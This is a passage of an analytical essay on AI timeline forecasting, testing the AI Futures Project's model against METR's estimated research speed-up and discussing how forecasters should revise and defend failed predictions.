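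The project graded most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace, but these are harder to check. It admitted that some were easy, such as the prediction that developers would train models to follow a written specification, which they already did when the scenario appeared. A reader complained that the scenario described models as "frequently updated" without specifying how often. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the project judged the real lead to be two months at most.

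### An outcome with less than a 4% chance

The project's later forecasts came from its simulation, the AI Futures Model. The first version predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). A major reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts only a little and felt "somewhat more confident" in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

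METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. If progress sped up 1.9-fold and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, then AI alone sped it up about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). According to Lifland and colleagues, the *AI 2027* scenario reaches this level five months later, in about April 2027. The pace ratio for this measure would then be 24 months divided by 19, or almost 1.3.

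Even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director and its most aggressive forecaster, the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. If METR had measured the speed-up exactly, a test at the 5% level would reject the model.

When the model was released, one of its authors told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that he was eager to get real data on speed-ups before full automation and compare them with the model's predictions. Because its authors had chosen this quantity in advance, critics who used it couldn't be accused of searching for the model's worst result.

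The measurement is much weaker than the test assumes. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If AI's share stays at 80%, its contribution could be between 1.24 and 2.6. Suppose we treat this as a 95% range and assume that the model's median was 1.25, with bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Combining the two uncertainties, as in the earlier test against an uncertain measurement, gives

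z = (ln 1.7 − ln 1.25) / √(0.18² + 0.19²) ≈ 1.2

If the model were sound, an estimate of 1.7 or more would then occur about 12% of the time instead of 4%. I had to guess the median, but any value between 1.1 and 1.4 gives a probability between 8% and 19%.

AI's share of the acceleration is uncertain too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably drove part of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, not in the compute used for experiments. If AI's share was 40%, AI accounted for a speed-up of only a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's redactions make the question hard to settle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

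The November estimate is therefore evidence against the model but doesn't refute it. If a rival forecaster had given a 40% chance to an estimate this high, the result would roughly triple the odds favoring the rival over the model with Kokotajlo's settings. The odds would rise more with his colleagues' settings, which made a speed-up of 1.7 even less likely. Zvi didn't find the result surprising and points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. But we can score a rival only if they wrote down a probability beforehand.

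### Keeping only the simulations that fit

Lifland and colleagues corrected the model's forecast by discarding the simulated paths that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. They left the model and its distributions unchanged. Among the remaining paths, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

This is ordinary probabilistic updating, which keeps the possibilities that agree with the evidence. But out of 10,000 paths with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7, so the new forecast depends on a part of the model that its authors had considered unlikely and had little reason to check. If the model's structure is wrong, filtering will still return the paths that fit best, even if none of them resembles the real process.

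Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Using the rough numbers in the test above, the model and the measurement are about equally precise, and combining them gives a speed-up of about 1.4. A forecaster who trusted both would expect less acceleration than in the filtered paths, and presumably a later date.

The team then added its May estimate, a speed-up of 1.2, as a second condition, and the predicted dates became later. Most paths that reached 1.7 in November had grown faster since May than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7. The model filtered only on the November figure had therefore overestimated acceleration when checked against the May estimate, which it hadn't used, though that estimate is also uncertain.

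The two estimates imply that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubled every 3.3 months, rising from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, survey data available in August implied a similar rate for coding, with the part of the speed-up above 1 doubling every 2 to 3.6 months. Kokotajlo set the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to his colleagues. The AI Futures Project put the coding speed-up at 2 in August. By mid-November, a five-month doubling time would have raised it to about 2.5, and a two-month doubling time to 3.8. The forecasters had evidence of faster growth and gave it less weight, though the survey data may have been too optimistic.

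Lifland and colleagues consider whether different settings or changes to the model's structure could explain the miss, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines three steps in the feedback loop through which AI improves AI: more capable models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the second has changed little, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. He argues that if AI isn't causing the faster progress, research effort must be producing more progress than expected, which would strengthen the third step instead. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to revise their view of at least one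 step.

Besides the filtered model, the team used simple extrapolations of research ability, automation levels and employees' reports, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Overall, the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

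Zvi complains that many people are only now making updates they should have made months ago, while Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly. We can partly test such complaints. If a forecaster's probabilities for a yes-or-no question are sound, the squared changes in their forecast, added up until the question resolves, should on average equal p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.16. A jump to 55% adds 0.12 to the sum, which is unremarkable, while a jump to 80% adds 0.36, more than twice the expected total. Surprising evidence can justify one large jump, but if a forecaster's squared changes regularly added up to more than expected, we could conclude that they had been overconfident before or were overreacting now.

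### Telling a repair from an excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge theories that scientists keep revising. He thought scientists could protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes led to new predictions. A revision is progressive if it makes predictions that the old version didn't and some of them come true. A series of revisions is degenerating if it only accommodates what people already know. By this standard the proposal of Neptune was progressive, because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet.

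The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision met the first half of the standard because it predicted smaller speed-ups before full automation, which anyone could later compare with data. If METR is right, that prediction failed, and the older scenario was closer on this point. The November 2026 revision's match with the speed-up of 1.7 doesn't count as a successful prediction, because the team selected the paths to match it. But that revision also makes new predictions that can be tested soon.

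The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and asked the experts about the forecasts that had failed. Many defended their original views and lost little confidence in them. Their defences fell into a few types, most of which are easy to recognise in debates about AI.

| Defence | What would make it more than an excuse |
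|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast weren't met | The conditions were in the forecast, and independent evidence shows that they failed |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | The forecast is right once we correct for the event |
| It almost happened | The forecaster had said what would count as close |
| Only the timing was off | A new date, and a reason for the delay that others can check |
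| Such things are unpredictable | The forecaster's earlier ranges were wide enough to reflect this |
| It was the right mistake to make | Nothing, as far as accuracy is concerned |
| An improbable thing happened | A record in which such things happen about as often as stated |

When a forecast gives a date, the timing is most of what the forecaster claimed. So many AI predictions come true eventually that it is tempting to excuse a missed date by saying only the timing was off. But even someone who predicts a capability every year until it arrives is right about the direction each time. The State of AI Report says that its own misses have more to do with timing than direction, and it still counts them as misses.

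A pace ratio can become a version of the same defence, because almost any delay can be expressed as a ratio. A scenario graded only in this way could never fail. To prevent this, the project could state in advance how much the ratios may differ before it gives up the idea of one common pace. They differed a great deal in November. According to the February grading, a central path at the speed of *AI 2027* would reach an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. The longest reported horizon was one work week at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter, so AI was still at less than a third of that target. On the research speed-up, it was five months ahead.

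People who call for precautions are at particular risk of defending a failed forecast as "the right mistake", since warning too early may do less harm than warning too late. That difference could be a good reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't make the probability any larger.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that their model was wrong and began to look for the reason, though they could have argued that an unlikely event, with a 4% chance, had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was even more specific about an error of his own. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he recalls expecting AI's time horizon to be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. He now puts the ratio at about 20 and says the error is plain in his earlier predictions. Because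 he gives both numbers, readers can see that he was off by a factor of about five and check whether his next estimate is better.

The November revision can be tested before the end of 2027. If the part of the speed-up above 1 keeps doubling every 3.3 months, the speed-up in AI progress should reach about 2.5 by the end of February 2027 and about 4 by the middle of June. If most of the acceleration came from a single jump or from extra compute for experiments, the figure should stay much closer to 1.7 or turn out to have been lower all along. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report is no evidence for this second forecast, because automating AI research may not be enough to automate everything else. That objection would still apply if the speed-up reached 4 in June 2027, although such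 a result would support the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.
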